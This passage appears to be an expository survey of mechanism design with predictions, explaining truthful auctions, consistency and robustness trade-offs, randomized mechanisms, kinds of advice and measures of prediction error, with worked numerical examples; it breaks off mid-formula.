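# Mechanism design with predictions: using advice when participants act strategically

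## Background: private information, truthful mechanisms and predictions

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making joint decisions when the participants hold information that the rule-maker lacks. For example, an auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a council choosing a site for a library does not know which spot each resident would prefer. The rule-maker can ask, but people who see how their answers affect the result may lie. Classical theory looks for rules under which no participant can gain by lying, but in some problems every such rule can produce a result far from the best possible one. Since 2022, a group of computer scientists has studied what changes when the rule-maker also has a prediction, usually made by machine learning from past data, which may be accurate or badly wrong. This field is called "mechanism design with predictions"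 or "learning-augmented mechanism design".

### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller has one item and three bidders, who value it at 10, 7 and 4. Each bidder knows only her own value, and the seller wants the item to go to whoever values it most. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* begins with two obvious payment rules that fail. If the highest bidder gets the item free, everyone exaggerates. If she pays her own bid, the bidder with value 10 gains nothing by bidding 10 and would rather bid slightly more than 7. She then has to guess what her rivals will bid, and a bad guess can give the item to someone who values it less.

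The economist William Vickrey's solution is to give the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the bidder with value 10 wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would win at the same price, because a rival's bid sets the price, and any bid below 7 would lose the item. The bidder with value 7 could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to her. The bidder with value 4 would lose 6 the same way. A bidder can't do better than bidding honestly even if her rivals are dishonest, because she gains from winning only when her value exceeds the highest rival bid, which is when an honest bid wins.

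The vocabulary of the field generalizes this example. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, where the setting allows money, payments. An *agent* is a participant with private information who acts in his or her own interest, and the private information is the agent's *type*: here a single number, in other problems a location or a list of processing times. An agent's *utility* is the value of the outcome to that agent minus the payment. Write vᵢ(a) for agent i's value for outcome a, v₋ᵢ for everyone else's reports, f for the outcome rule and pᵢ for the payment. The mechanism is *truthful* if, for every agent, every true type vᵢ, every possible lie vᵢ′ and all v₋ᵢ,

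vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ).

Truthful mechanisms are also called "strategyproof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". A randomized mechanism is *universally truthful* if honesty is best for every outcome of its coin tosses. It is *truthful in expectation*, a weaker condition, if honesty is best on average over the coin tosses.

Researchers compare a mechanism's result with what someone who knew all the types could achieve. The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case over all instances, so 1 is perfect. For revenue, the ratio is usually the highest possible revenue divided by the mechanism's revenue, so it is again at least 1. In the example, the second-price auction picks the right winner but collects 7 against a benchmark of 10, a ratio of 10/7 on this instance.

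### Tools for building truthful mechanisms

Nisan proves that in a truthful mechanism, when the other agents' reports are fixed, agent i faces a menu with one price for each outcome she can bring about, and she always receives the outcome that is best for her at those prices. Her report can change which outcome she gets, but not the price of any outcome. Most constructions in the field rely on this fact.

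When a type is one number, the menu has two entries, winning and losing, and the economist Roger Myerson showed which allocation rules can be made truthful. Xu and Lu (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, state his result in the form later papers use. An allocation rule is *monotone* if a winner who raises her bid, while the others keep theirs, still wins. If losers pay nothing, exactly one payment rule makes a monotone allocation rule truthful. Under it, the winner pays her *threshold payment*, the bid below which she would lose. No payment rule can make a non-monotone allocation rule truthful. For example, suppose the second-highest bidder wins. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the middle bidder wins at some price of at most 7. If her value were 11, she would lose by bidding honestly, so she would bid 7 instead and win at a profit.

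Many problems have richer types. The owner of a machine may need a different time for each of twenty jobs, and "raising the bid" then has no single meaning. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, work with a condition that compares outcomes in pairs. If an agent's report changes from vᵢ to vᵢ′ and the outcome moves from a to b, then

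vᵢ′(b) − vᵢ′(a) ≥ vᵢ(b) − vᵢ(a).

In words, the outcome may change from a to b only if the agent's reported value for b relative to a has not fallen. This condition is called *weak monotonicity*, and every deterministic truthful mechanism satisfies it. To see why, note that an agent of type vᵢ must prefer a at its price to b at its price, and an agent of type vᵢ′ must prefer the reverse. Adding the two inequalities cancels the prices. For machines and jobs, the condition implies that if an owner lowers her reported times on every job she has and raises them on every job she does not have, her set of jobs stays the same. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) uses this fact heavily.

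Weak monotonicity is also enough for truthfulness when the possible types form a convex set, but Bikhchandani and colleagues give a small example where it is not enough. There are three outcomes, and three possible types value them at (0, 55, 70), (0, 60, 85) and (0, 40, 75). The rule gives the first type the first outcome, the second type the second and the third type the third. Every pair of types satisfies weak monotonicity, but no prices make the rule truthful. If the first outcome's price is 0, the second must cost at least 55, or the first type would pretend to be the second. The third must cost at least 25 more than the second, or the second type would pretend to be the third. The third outcome must therefore cost at least 80, but the third type values it at only 75, so the third type would pretend to be the first.

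Checking all pairs of reports is laborious, so designers often start from a family of mechanisms that is truthful by construction. The *VCG mechanism*, named after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, picks the outcome with the largest total value and charges each agent the loss that her presence causes the others. In the auction, the other two bidders would get a total value of 7 if the top bidder stayed away and 0 when she is there, so she pays 7. The second-price auction is therefore a special case. Honesty is best because an agent's utility equals the total value of the outcome minus a term she cannot influence, so she wants the mechanism to maximize the true total.

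The weighted form of VCG, the *affine maximizer*, keeps this logic and adds constants. The designer fixes a positive weight wᵢ for each agent, a bonus cₐ for each outcome and a set A′ of allowed outcomes. The mechanism then picks the a in A′ that maximizes

cₐ + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(a),

with payments rescaled to match. Give the bidder with value 7 a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. The scores become 10, 14 and 4, she wins, and she pays 5, the bid at which her doubled score would only tie with 10. Nobody gains by lying, although the item has gone to the wrong bidder. Kevin Roberts proved that when agents may value outcomes in any way at all and at least three outcomes are possible, affine maximizers are the only truthful deterministic mechanisms. For mechanism design with predictions this matters a good deal, because weights, bonuses and allowed outcomes are all constants that the designer chooses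 before anyone reports. She can choose them with the help of a forecast and leave every incentive inequality intact.

Truthfulness is much more restrictive without money. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if voters may rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can win, the only truthful rule is a dictatorship. Useful mechanisms without money exist when preferences have more structure, for instance when each agent only wants a facility nearby.

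### What truthfulness costs in the worst case

In truthful scheduling, a mechanism assigns jobs to m machines, and only a machine's owner knows its processing times. The aim is to minimize the makespan, the finishing time of the busiest machine. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has an approximation ratio better than m, which VCG attains. Their proof allows unlimited computing power, so the whole loss comes from incentives. Randomization at best roughly halves the ratio. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves a lower bound of (m+1)/2, even for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, and an older mechanism reaches (m+5)/2.

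If a seller measures revenue against the highest value, and all values lie between 1 and h, no deterministic truthful auction has a ratio better than h. When every bid is 1, someone must win at a price of at most 1. If the winner's value were h instead, that price could not rise, so the seller would earn at most 1 when the highest value is h.

### Predictions, consistency and robustness

Both bounds describe bad cases about which the designer knows nothing in advance. Economists have traditionally addressed this with Bayesian design, which assumes a known probability distribution over types. Tan's *Learning-augmented mechanism design* places predictions between that assumption and pure worst-case analysis. A *prediction*, or piece of advice, is information the mechanism has, before agents report, about their types or about a good outcome. It may be inaccurate, so its value needs two separate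 measurements.

Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, define them for a cost C. Let P be the agents' true types, ŷ the prediction, y(P) the correct prediction for P, f(P, ŷ) the outcome and OPT(P) the lowest possible cost. Then:

- consistency = the maximum over all P of C(f(P, y(P)), P) / OPT(P)
- robustness = the maximum over all P and all ŷ of C(f(P, ŷ), P) / OPT(P)
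- γ(η) = the maximum of the same ratio over all P and all ŷ whose error is at most η

Consistency is still a worst-case guarantee, over all instances where the prediction is right. The function γ equals the consistency at η = 0 and rises to the robustness as η grows without limit. What η measures varies from problem to problem. Xu and Lu add *error tolerance*, the largest error up to which a mechanism keeps a good guarantee. The *frontier* of a problem is the set of consistency and robustness pairs in which neither number can improve without the other getting worse.

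Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that even a pair on the frontier may not control performance when the error is small but nonzero. They also note that a bound that keeps growing with the error gives no robustness.

Two truthful mechanisms are always available. The first always follows the advice. If a forecast puts the highest value at 10, the seller posts a price of 10 and sells to anyone who accepts. When the forecast is exact, she collects the full 10, so the consistency is 1. When the highest value turns out to be 9.9, she sells nothing and the ratio is infinite, as Xu and Lu observe. The second mechanism ignores the advice and runs a second-price auction. Its revenue ratio is at most h whether the forecast is good or bad, so consistency and robustness are both h. For a seller facing values between 1 and 100, the (consistency,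 robustness) pairs are (1, ∞) for the first mechanism and (100, 100) for the second. The field mainly studies mechanisms that fall between these extremes.

### From an unknown future to hidden information

The two measures come from online algorithms, which must act before all their input arrives. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, studied a small, fast memory that must drop an item whenever a new one comes in. With perfect foresight, the best choice is to drop the item whose next use is furthest away. They showed that applying this rule to predicted times can give results arbitrarily worse than the best possible. In their example, the memory has two slots, and the predictor keeps forecasting that an item will be needed soon when it won't be needed for a long time. That item stays in one slot, while two others are requested in turn and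 replace each other in the second slot at every request.

Their terms differed a little from today's, with "robust" meaning that performance decays gently as the error grows and "competitive" meaning a cap that holds for any error. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) used "robust" for the cap in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, which dates from a 2018 conference, and that became the standard usage. One of their problems illustrates the trade-off between consistency and robustness. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and does not know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best deterministic ratio is 2. With one, she picks a number λ between 0 and 1, buys around day λb if the forecast is for at least b days, and otherwise waits until around day b/λ. This is (1+λ)-consistent and (1+1/λ)-robust. For b = 10 and λ = ½, she buys on day 5 or day 20,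 and her ratio is at most 1.5 with a correct forecast and at most 3 with any forecast.

In 2017, Andrés Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii used predicted bids to set minimum prices in auctions, but, as Agrawal and colleagues note, without a bound on robustness. Systematic work on predictions with strategic agents began in the spring of 2022 with two independent papers. Agrawal and colleagues studied the placement of a facility, while Xu and Lu studied four problems: a single-item auction, the purchase of a path through a network, scheduling, and the placement of two facilities. Within about a year, there was enough work for Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan (2023) to compile an annotated reading list, *Mechanism Design with Predictions*.

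The definitions carried over almost unchanged, but the missing information is of a different kind. A skier learns the length of the ski season day by day, and that length does not depend on how the skier's algorithm uses the forecast. An agent's type stays hidden unless the agent chooses to report it, and the agent makes that choice knowing the rule and, in the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the prediction as well. They use the prediction to select one truthful mechanism out of many before any reports arrive. A wrong prediction can then spoil the outcome, but agents still cannot gain by lying, as long as they cannot influence the prediction.

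It also means that a report is poor evidence about the prediction. A seller who expected a bid of 10 and receives 4 cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or the bidder is underbidding to make it look wrong. Online algorithms typically protect against bad advice by switching to a prediction-free method once the advice looks bad. This safeguard can make a mechanism untruthful, because bidders may misreport to trigger the switch.

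## Why a mechanism cannot test the advice and then drop it

A caching program that follows a forecast can guard against a bad one by simulating a classical rule alongside the forecast-following rule, counting the misses of each, and switching when the forecast does badly. Switching causes some misses of its own, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because the two rules keep different items in memory. But the count is reliable, because the requests don't depend on which rule the program uses. An auctioneer would have to check the forecast against bids, and the bidders have a stake in which rule the auctioneer uses.

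### A bid that makes the forecast look wrong

Suppose a forecast puts bidder 1's value for an item at 100, and bidder 2 bids 40. The seller wants to earn nearly 100 if the forecast is accurate and to fall back on a second-price auction if it isn't, so she announces a switching rule. If bidder 1 bids at least 90, the seller treats the forecast as confirmed and sells bidder 1 the item for 90. If bidder 1 bids less, the seller runs a second-price auction.

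Suppose bidder 1's value is 100, as predicted. If she bids honestly, she pays 90 and gains 10. If she bids 80, the forecast looks wrong, the auction runs, and she beats bidder 2, pays 40 and gains 60. Despite a perfect forecast, the seller earns only what a second-price auction would have earned without one. Her bid also gives the seller false evidence that the forecast was 20 too high.

Either half of the rule would be truthful alone, because neither a fixed price of 90 nor a second-price auction gives bidder 1 a reason to lie. Under the switching rule, however, her bid determines whether she is offered the item at 90 or at 40, so she bids to get it at 40. This violates the *taxation principle*, another name for the menu result in Nisan's introduction. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) states the principle for bundles of items.

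Changing the payments won't fix the rule. Bidder 1 wins with every bid above 40, so the allocation is monotone, and by Myerson's theorem the only truthful payment is the threshold of 40. If the seller would sell to her when she bids 41 or 80, he cannot charge her more than 40 at any bid, however good the forecast is.

### The repair and its cost

The seller therefore has to change who wins. Xu and Lu consider a rule where bidder 1 wins if her bid reaches a bar based on the forecast. Otherwise, the seller ignores her and sells to the highest remaining bidder. With the bar at 90 and bidder 2 still bidding 40, the two rules compare as follows.

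| Bidder 1's bid | Switching rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Loses | Loses |
| Between 40 and 90 | Wins, pays 40 | Loses |
| 90 or more | Wins, pays 90 | Wins, pays 90 |

The threshold is now 90. A bidder with value 100 gains 10 if she bids honestly and nothing if she bids 80. A bidder with value 85 could win only by paying 90, so she also bids honestly and loses.

In that last case, a second-price auction would have sold the item to the bidder with value 85 for 40. The repaired rule instead gives it to bidder 2, who values it at 40. With no third bidder to set a price, bidder 2 pays only the lowest permitted bid, which is 1 in Xu and Lu's model. A forecast that was 15 too high has cut revenue from 40 to 1. The seller may well regret rejecting a bid of 85, but cannot accept it, because bidders with value 100 would then bid 85 too. The main question when using advice as a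 price floor is how far below the forecast to set that floor.

A mechanism can sometimes use participants' reports to choose between two procedures, but only under strict conditions. Computer scientists encountered this problem long before they worked with predictions, when they tried to run two approximation algorithms and keep the better result. Even if both algorithms are monotone, a higher bid may cause the mechanism to choose the one under which the bidder loses. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (2009) credits Mu'alem and Nisan with a stricter property, *bitonicity*, that keeps the combined algorithm monotone. The designer has to check the combined rule as a whole and compute threshold payments from it.

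### Truthful for every fixed prediction

Agents know the prediction ŷ before they report, so they treat it as a constant. If some agent could gain by lying at even one value of ŷ, the mechanism is untruthful whenever that value is predicted. The truthfulness inequality must therefore hold separately for every fixed ŷ, whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) includes this condition in its model, requiring the rule that turns reports into a schedule to be truthful for each prediction.

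Conversely, any collection of truthful mechanisms, one for each possible forecast, gives a truthful mechanism with advice if we run the one that matches the forecast received. Reports don't affect which mechanism runs, so nobody can gain by lying. A truthful mechanism with advice is thus a lookup table that assigns an ordinary truthful mechanism to each forecast. The switching rule cannot be an entry in this table because it is not truthful when the forecast is 100.

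Known lower bounds for truthful mechanisms also apply to the robustness of truthful mechanisms that use predictions. Robustness covers every combination of instance and prediction, including all the instances paired with one particular prediction. When the prediction is fixed, the mechanism is an ordinary truthful mechanism and cannot beat the bound for such mechanisms. Chan and colleagues apply this to scheduling on m machines, where Christodoulou and colleagues proved a lower bound of m for deterministic truthful mechanisms. The robustness of such a mechanism is therefore at least m, however detailed the prediction. Similarly, a deterministic truthful sale of one item with values between 1 and h has a robustness of at least h. Demanding too much consistency can make robustness even worse. Chan and colleagues prove that a deterministic truthful mechanism that schedules optimally whenever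 the prediction is right has no finite robustness.

These bounds don't apply to consistency because it is measured for each row of the table only on instances where that row's forecast is correct. The proof of the bound h, for example, requires one mechanism to handle both an instance where every value is 1 and an instance where one value is h. The correct forecast of the highest value is 1 in the first instance and h in the second, so the two instances belong to different rows.

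The principle also requires advice to act through quantities that an agent's own report cannot change. These can include other agents' reports, so a mechanism can test a forecast about one bidder against her rivals' bids. *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information* (Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm, 2023) gives the example of an auctioneer who sets a bidder a minimum price of $10, partly because the bidder usually spends heavily and partly because all the other bids cluster around $10. If the item went to a rival whenever the bidder refused the price, the rival would have a reason to push the price up. In the paper's mechanism, a bidder whose price exceeds her value gets nothing, and her items do not pass to anyone else.

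Designers have found several suitable quantities. When a group chooses a location, they add imaginary votes at the predicted spot. In scheduling and path buying, they multiply each report by a weight computed from the forecast. A seller of one item can set minimum bids, and a seller of unlimited copies can post a predicted price. With many items, the forecast can shape the payments, the allowed outcomes or the goods agents start with. If the sale takes place over time, the forecast can guide its timing, and the seller can learn from bidders who have already acted.

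### Trusting the advice with a fixed probability

For some problems, no deterministic rule gives even a weak guarantee. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller with unlimited copies of a product, such as a software licence, and a forecast of the best single price. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 and there are three buyers, one who values a copy at 1,000 and two who value it at 10. The forecast is right. To earn even 100, a tenth of the possible revenue, the seller must charge the high buyer at least 80, because the other two can pay at most 20 between them. By the taxation principle, a buyer's price cannot depend on her own bid, so she must face a price of at least 80 whenever her two rivals bid 10. The same argument applies to each buyer. If all three instead value a copy at 10, nobody buys and the seller earns nothing, although a price of 10 would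 have earned 30. Prasad and colleagues prove that every deterministic truthful mechanism in this market fails in this way, however small a share of revenue the seller asks for.

The seller can avoid this problem by choosing at random, before looking at any bids, whether to use the advice. With probability a, the seller follows the advice completely, and otherwise runs the best available mechanism that ignores it. Suppose following the advice earns the full benchmark when the advice is right and possibly nothing when it is wrong, while the fallback mechanism always earns at least a fraction 1/λ of its benchmark. Measured as fractions of revenue, where higher is better, consistency is then at least a and robustness is at least (1−a)/λ.

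A seller of one item facing values between 1 and 100 can flip a fair coin to choose between the two extreme mechanisms, whose consistency and robustness ratios are (1, ∞) and (100, 100). This gives ratios of roughly (2, 200). The worst-case guarantee is half that of the second mechanism, but the seller comes within a factor of 2 of the best possible revenue whenever the forecast is right.

Designers can also toss a coin between two more refined mechanisms. *Selling an Item Among a Strategic Bidder and a Profiled Agent* (2025) does this for a sale with one strategic bidder and one agent whose value the seller predicts. One mechanism guarantees fractions of about 0.37 for both consistency and robustness, and the other guarantees about 1 for consistency and about 0.09 for robustness. A fair coin gives the averages, about 0.68 for consistency and about 0.23 for robustness.

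The probability a must not depend on the bids. Suppose the earlier bidder, with value 100 and a rival who bids 40, faces a seller who applies the repaired rule with probability 0.9 if she bids at least 90 and with probability 0.1 if she bids less. This is the switching rule with some noise added, and it still rewards underbidding. An honest bid earns her 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 on average, while a bid of 80 earns 0.9 × 60 = 54.

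Coin-tossing works much less well when the goal is to minimize a quantity such as completion time than when it is to maximize revenue. Bad advice can lose a seller at most the revenue from the tosses on which the mechanism follows it, but a bad schedule can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the forecast assigns a job to a machine that needs 1,000 hours, while another machine needs 1. Even if the mechanism follows the forecast only one time in ten, the expected time is over 100 hours, and that 1,000 could be a million. A mechanism for such a problem must limit the damage when it follows the advice, for instance by letting a very bad report outweigh the forecast.

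In the market with unlimited copies, Prasad and colleagues prove that no universally truthful mechanism has a better trade-off between consistency and robustness for revenue than the baseline. Balcan and colleagues call high values of the two measures "trivial to achieve" in their setting, citing the coin toss, but object that it does badly when the forecast is slightly too high. With a forecast of 100, a rival bid of 40 and a fair coin, the seller expects 70 if bidder 1's value is 100. If her value is 99, she refuses the posted price of 100 and the expected revenue drops to 20. Posting 95 instead would have raised it to 67.50. Balcan and colleagues' own mechanism draws a discount at random from a range of sizes, so the seller still earns something from a forecast that is slightly too high.

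### Truthful for every toss, or only on average

A coin toss between two deterministic truthful mechanisms is universally truthful, because the agent faces a truthful mechanism whichever way the coin lands. Other mechanisms are truthful only in expectation. Suppose a single bidder has a value v between 0 and 100, a bid of b wins with probability b/100, and the winner pays b/2. Her expected gain is (b/100)(v − b/2), which is highest at b = v. With value 80, she bids 80 and expects to gain 32. The seller could instead draw a price at random between 0 and 100 and sell at that price if the bid reaches it. A bid of 80 would then win just as often, at the same average price.

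The two sales are identical on average, but only the random price is universally truthful. A bidder who learned that the price was 30 would still be happy to bid 80 and pay 30. In the other sale, a bidder who learned that any bid above 30 would win would bid 31 and pay 15.50. A risk-averse bidder in that sale may also prefer to bid 90 instead of 80, because this raises her chance of winning from 80% to 90% and lowers her expected gain only from 32 to 31.50. *Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation* (2009) notes that randomized methods sometimes assume risk-neutral players. Universally truthful mechanisms do not need this assumption.

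A seller can also keep the advice secret, so that the buyer decides without knowing it. The mechanism then has to be truthful only on average over the advice, not for each forecast separately. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) analyses a seller who knows the distribution of a buyer's value and holds a signal that either equals the value or is an unrelated draw from the same distribution. Consistency is the share of the buyer's value that the seller earns when the signal is accurate. Robustness is the seller's revenue when the signal is inaccurate, as a share of the best revenue possible without a signal. Charging either the signal or the standard price, with equal probability, guarantees ½ on both measures. The best mechanism with a hidden signal guarantees about 0.82 on both.

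Tang and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism with perfect consistency and a robustness of ½. The seller sets a default price based on the signal and offers the buyer a discount if she correctly guesses the signal. If she knows the signal is accurate, she can guess it because it equals her own value. If she knows it is a random draw, she has little chance of guessing it and must decide whether to accept the default price. All this requires the buyer to know how reliable the signal is but not what it is. Tang and colleagues think this is plausible for online shoppers, who often know whether they have shared personal data or browsed anonymously.

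## What the advice says and how its error is measured

In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, a forecaster could give the seller several kinds of correct advice. The forecaster could predict all three values, or only that the highest is 10. She could also recommend giving the item to the first bidder, or predict that this bidder's value is at least 8. These kinds of advice need different data and are useful for different purposes.

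### Types of advice

The most detailed advice predicts every agent's type. Xu and Lu use this form and suggest that, in repeated auctions, the predictions could come from past bids. Such advice is realistic when the same agents return and the designer has records on each of them. It requires a lot of data when each type consists of many numbers. For example, a full forecast for 10 machines and 200 jobs contains 2,000 processing times.

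Advice that only summarizes participants' preferences requires less information than a prediction for each participant. Agrawal and colleagues give their mechanism a single point, the predicted best location for a facility. If the facility is a library, a council could calculate this point from predictions of where each resident wants it, but could also estimate it from a population map without knowing anything about individuals. In auctions, the usual summary is the highest value any bidder places on the item, which a seller can estimate from the prices of similar items.

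Output advice recommends an outcome without describing the agents' types. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Vlachos (2024), in *Mechanism Design Augmented with Output Advice*, propose it for cases where data on types are private or missing. Auction records, for example, may list the winners and perhaps the prices, but not what the losers would have paid. The recommendation can also come from a program that the designer treats as a black box. Even with accurate data, that recommendation may be poor, because the best outcome can be too hard to compute and the program may return an approximation. A predicted best location is both a summary and a recommended outcome.

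Sometimes the designer only needs to know who an important agent is. In *Knowing Who, Not How Much*, Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis (2026) study a planner who wants to give an item to the person who values it most, but can only identify that person through burdens such as waiting times and paperwork. These burdens benefit nobody, so the planner tries to maximize the winner's value minus her burden. If the planner knows that the highest value is 100, but not whose it is, a burden of 99 would single that person out but leave her a gain of only 1. A lottery among n people imposes no burden but picks her only one time in n. Goldner and colleagues prove that even with exact knowledge of the highest value, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/log n of that value. A planner who knows which person has the highest value can give her the item without any burden, and a model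 that classifies each person as "highest" or "not highest" provides enough information to do this.

By contrast, Balcan and colleagues prove that advice describing only the efficient allocation is too weak to help a seller raise more revenue than VCG. A seller who knows only that the first bidder should beat a rival who bids 7 cannot rule out that the first bidder's value is barely above 7, so the advice does not justify charging more than 7.

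In Balcan and colleagues' model, the advice is a set that supposedly contains the agent's type, which suits people with partial knowledge. A homeowners' association raising money for a swimming pool may guess that a family with children would give at least $300 if the pool were within a block of their house, but only $100 if it were more than two blocks away. The set can also depend on other agents' reports, for example when an auctioneer sees all the other bids cluster around $10.

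A large data set almost always contains errors, even if it comes from an excellent model. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) therefore defines *mostly approximately correct* (MAC) predictions. A list of predicted locations is MAC(ε, δ) if at least a fraction 1 − δ of them lie within distance ε of their true locations, where δ is below ½. The rest may be wrong by any amount, and the errors need not be independent. For example, if 50 of a town's 1,000 residents have moved since the last census, the census is a MAC(0, 0.05) prediction of where people live. A designer can estimate ε and δ by testing a model on cases with known answers. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) studies both MAC lists and single predicted locations.

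### Why more detail can help

Suppose a council wants to place a facility on a street to minimize the longest distance anyone travels. The forecast "the best location is 5" is correct if the residents live at 0 and 10, and also if they live at 4 and 6, so a mechanism with good consistency must do well in both cases. A forecast of every resident's location can be correct in only one of them. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024), in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions*, explain that more refined predictions "bind on fewer instances". In the lookup table of truthful mechanisms, a more detailed forecast splits one row into many, and the designer can choose a different mechanism for each. She can also ignore the extra detail, so the frontier cannot get worse.

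In scheduling, the extra detail seems to help. A known mechanism that receives a forecast of every processing time has constant consistency and robustness proportional to the number of machines, m. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that a weighted VCG mechanism with constant consistency that receives only a recommended assignment has robustness of order m² at best. For the facility on a street, the extra detail does not help. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a mechanism with consistency 1 + δ, for any δ between 0 and ½, cannot have robustness better than 2 − δ, even if it receives every predicted location. A mechanism that receives only the predicted best location reaches this bound.

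A more detailed forecast also has more chances to be wrong, and a forecast of 2,000 processing times will almost never be entirely correct. A mechanism's practical value therefore depends on how it performs when errors are small, and the choice of error measure determines which errors count as small.

### Three measures of error

There is no standard measure of prediction error. Zhao and colleagues insist on specifying separately, for each result, what is predicted, the objective, the error measure and the form of truthfulness guaranteed. All the measures below depend on the agents' true types, so they are used to prove guarantees and can't be calculated before the agents report.

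For a predicted best location ô, Agrawal and colleagues use the *normalized distance*

η = d(ô, o(P)) / C(o(P), P),

the distance between the predicted and true best locations divided by the lowest possible cost. If the residents live at 0 and 10, the best location is 5 and the longest distance is 5, so a forecast of 6 has an error of 0.2. If they live at 4 and 6, the same forecast has an error of 1. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, analyse a mechanism whose approximation ratio is at most 1 + min(1, η), and prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism does better. It builds at 6 in both cases, and the ratios are 6/5 = 1.2 and 2/1 = 2, exactly as the formula predicts.

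Normalized distance does not account for the direction of an error. In an example from Christodoulou and colleagues, the goal is to minimize total distance, with 50 people at 0 and 49 at 1. The best location for the facility is 0, with a total distance of 49. A facility at 1 would be nearly as good, with a total of 50, while one at −1 would have a total of 148. Predictions of 1 and −1 still have the same error, because both are a distance of 1 from the best location.

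For numerical types, Xu and Lu use the *largest ratio* between true and predicted values,

η = maxᵢ max(vᵢ / v̂ᵢ, v̂ᵢ / vᵢ),

where 1 means no error. In scheduling, the maximum runs over every pair of a machine and a job. A single number can therefore determine the error, even if it has no effect on the best outcome. Suppose two machines must process two jobs, with these times in hours:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
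|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1 | forecast 10, true 10,000 |
| Machine B | 10 | 1 |

The other three forecasts are exact. With either the forecast times or the true times, the best assignment gives job 1 to machine A and job 2 to machine B, and both finish after one hour. Giving job 2 to machine A would be worse in both cases. But the ratio error η is 1,000. Xu and Lu's guarantee for scheduling grows with η², which is a million here, so only their bound for arbitrary predictions is useful.

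Christodoulou and colleagues propose a measure that works for any type of problem, the *quality of recommendation*

ρ̂ = C(t, â) / OPT(t),

where t stands for the true types and â for the recommended outcome. It is the approximation ratio the designer would get by simply following the advice. For welfare, the fraction is turned over, so 1 is again perfect. If the advice consists of predicted types, â is the best outcome for those types. In the scheduling example ρ̂ = 1, because the recommended assignment is still the best one. For the facility, ρ̂ is 50/49 ≈ 1.02 at location 1 and 148/49 ≈ 3.02 at location −1. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that ρ̂ is never more than 1 + η when η is the normalized distance. They also ran a location mechanism on real data, including social media posts, shared cars and earthquakes. As the mechanism's results got worse, η often grew far beyond ρ̂, especially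 for the earthquakes.

This measure also leaves out useful information. The advice "give the item to bidder 1" has perfect quality whether her value is 8 or 80, although a seller setting a price needs to know which. It also doesn't distinguish advice that is bad throughout from advice with one bad part. Suppose a recommended schedule gives each of 100 machines one job. If 99 of the jobs take an hour and the last takes 1,000 hours, ρ̂ can be 1,000. A mechanism that collects processing times could move that one job and keep the rest of the schedule.

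Barak and colleagues make a similar point with two facilities. Suppose 50 people live at 0 and 50 at 1, and the forecast is right except that it places one of the people at 1 a million miles away. The best plan for the forecast puts one facility at 0 and the other at the false location. The 50 people at 1 then travel a distance of 1 each, although with facilities at 0 and 1 nobody would have to travel. The forecast's error is large whether it is measured by distance or by the quality of the recommended plan. As a MAC prediction, however, it has δ = 0.01, and Barak and colleagues show that a truthful mechanism can benefit from combining such a forecast with the agents' reports. But δ counts all agents equally. If a forecast is right for 99 of 100 bidders and wrong about the highest one, δ is again 0.01, but a seller who relies on it may lose almost all her revenue.

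A small error doesn't guarantee a good result either. Christodoulou and colleagues describe such a case, shown here with 11 machines and 10 jobs. The forecast is that every job takes 1 hour on any of the first ten machines and 1.01 hours on the last, but each job actually takes 0.99 hours on the last. The ratio error is about 1.02 and the quality of the recommended assignment is 1. Yet two published mechanisms that use forecasts of all processing times send every job to the last machine, which then runs for 9.9 hours, when giving one job to each of the other machines would have taken 1 hour. The bad result comes from the mechanisms, which respond abruptly to a tiny change.

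### Overestimates and underestimates

For a seller, the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose a bidder values the item at 100. If the forecast is "at least 90" and the seller charges 90, the seller earns 10 less than with a perfect forecast. If the forecast is "at least 110" and the seller charges 110, the bidder refuses and the seller loses the whole 100. The ratio error is about 1.11 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, so by this measure the forecast that loses the sale is slightly better.

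Balcan and colleagues use a measure with a sign. Let w be the highest total value that any outcome can achieve, and let Tᵢ be the set that supposedly contains agent i's type θᵢ. The error is

errᵢ = min over θ̃ᵢ in Tᵢ of w(θ̃ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − w(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ),

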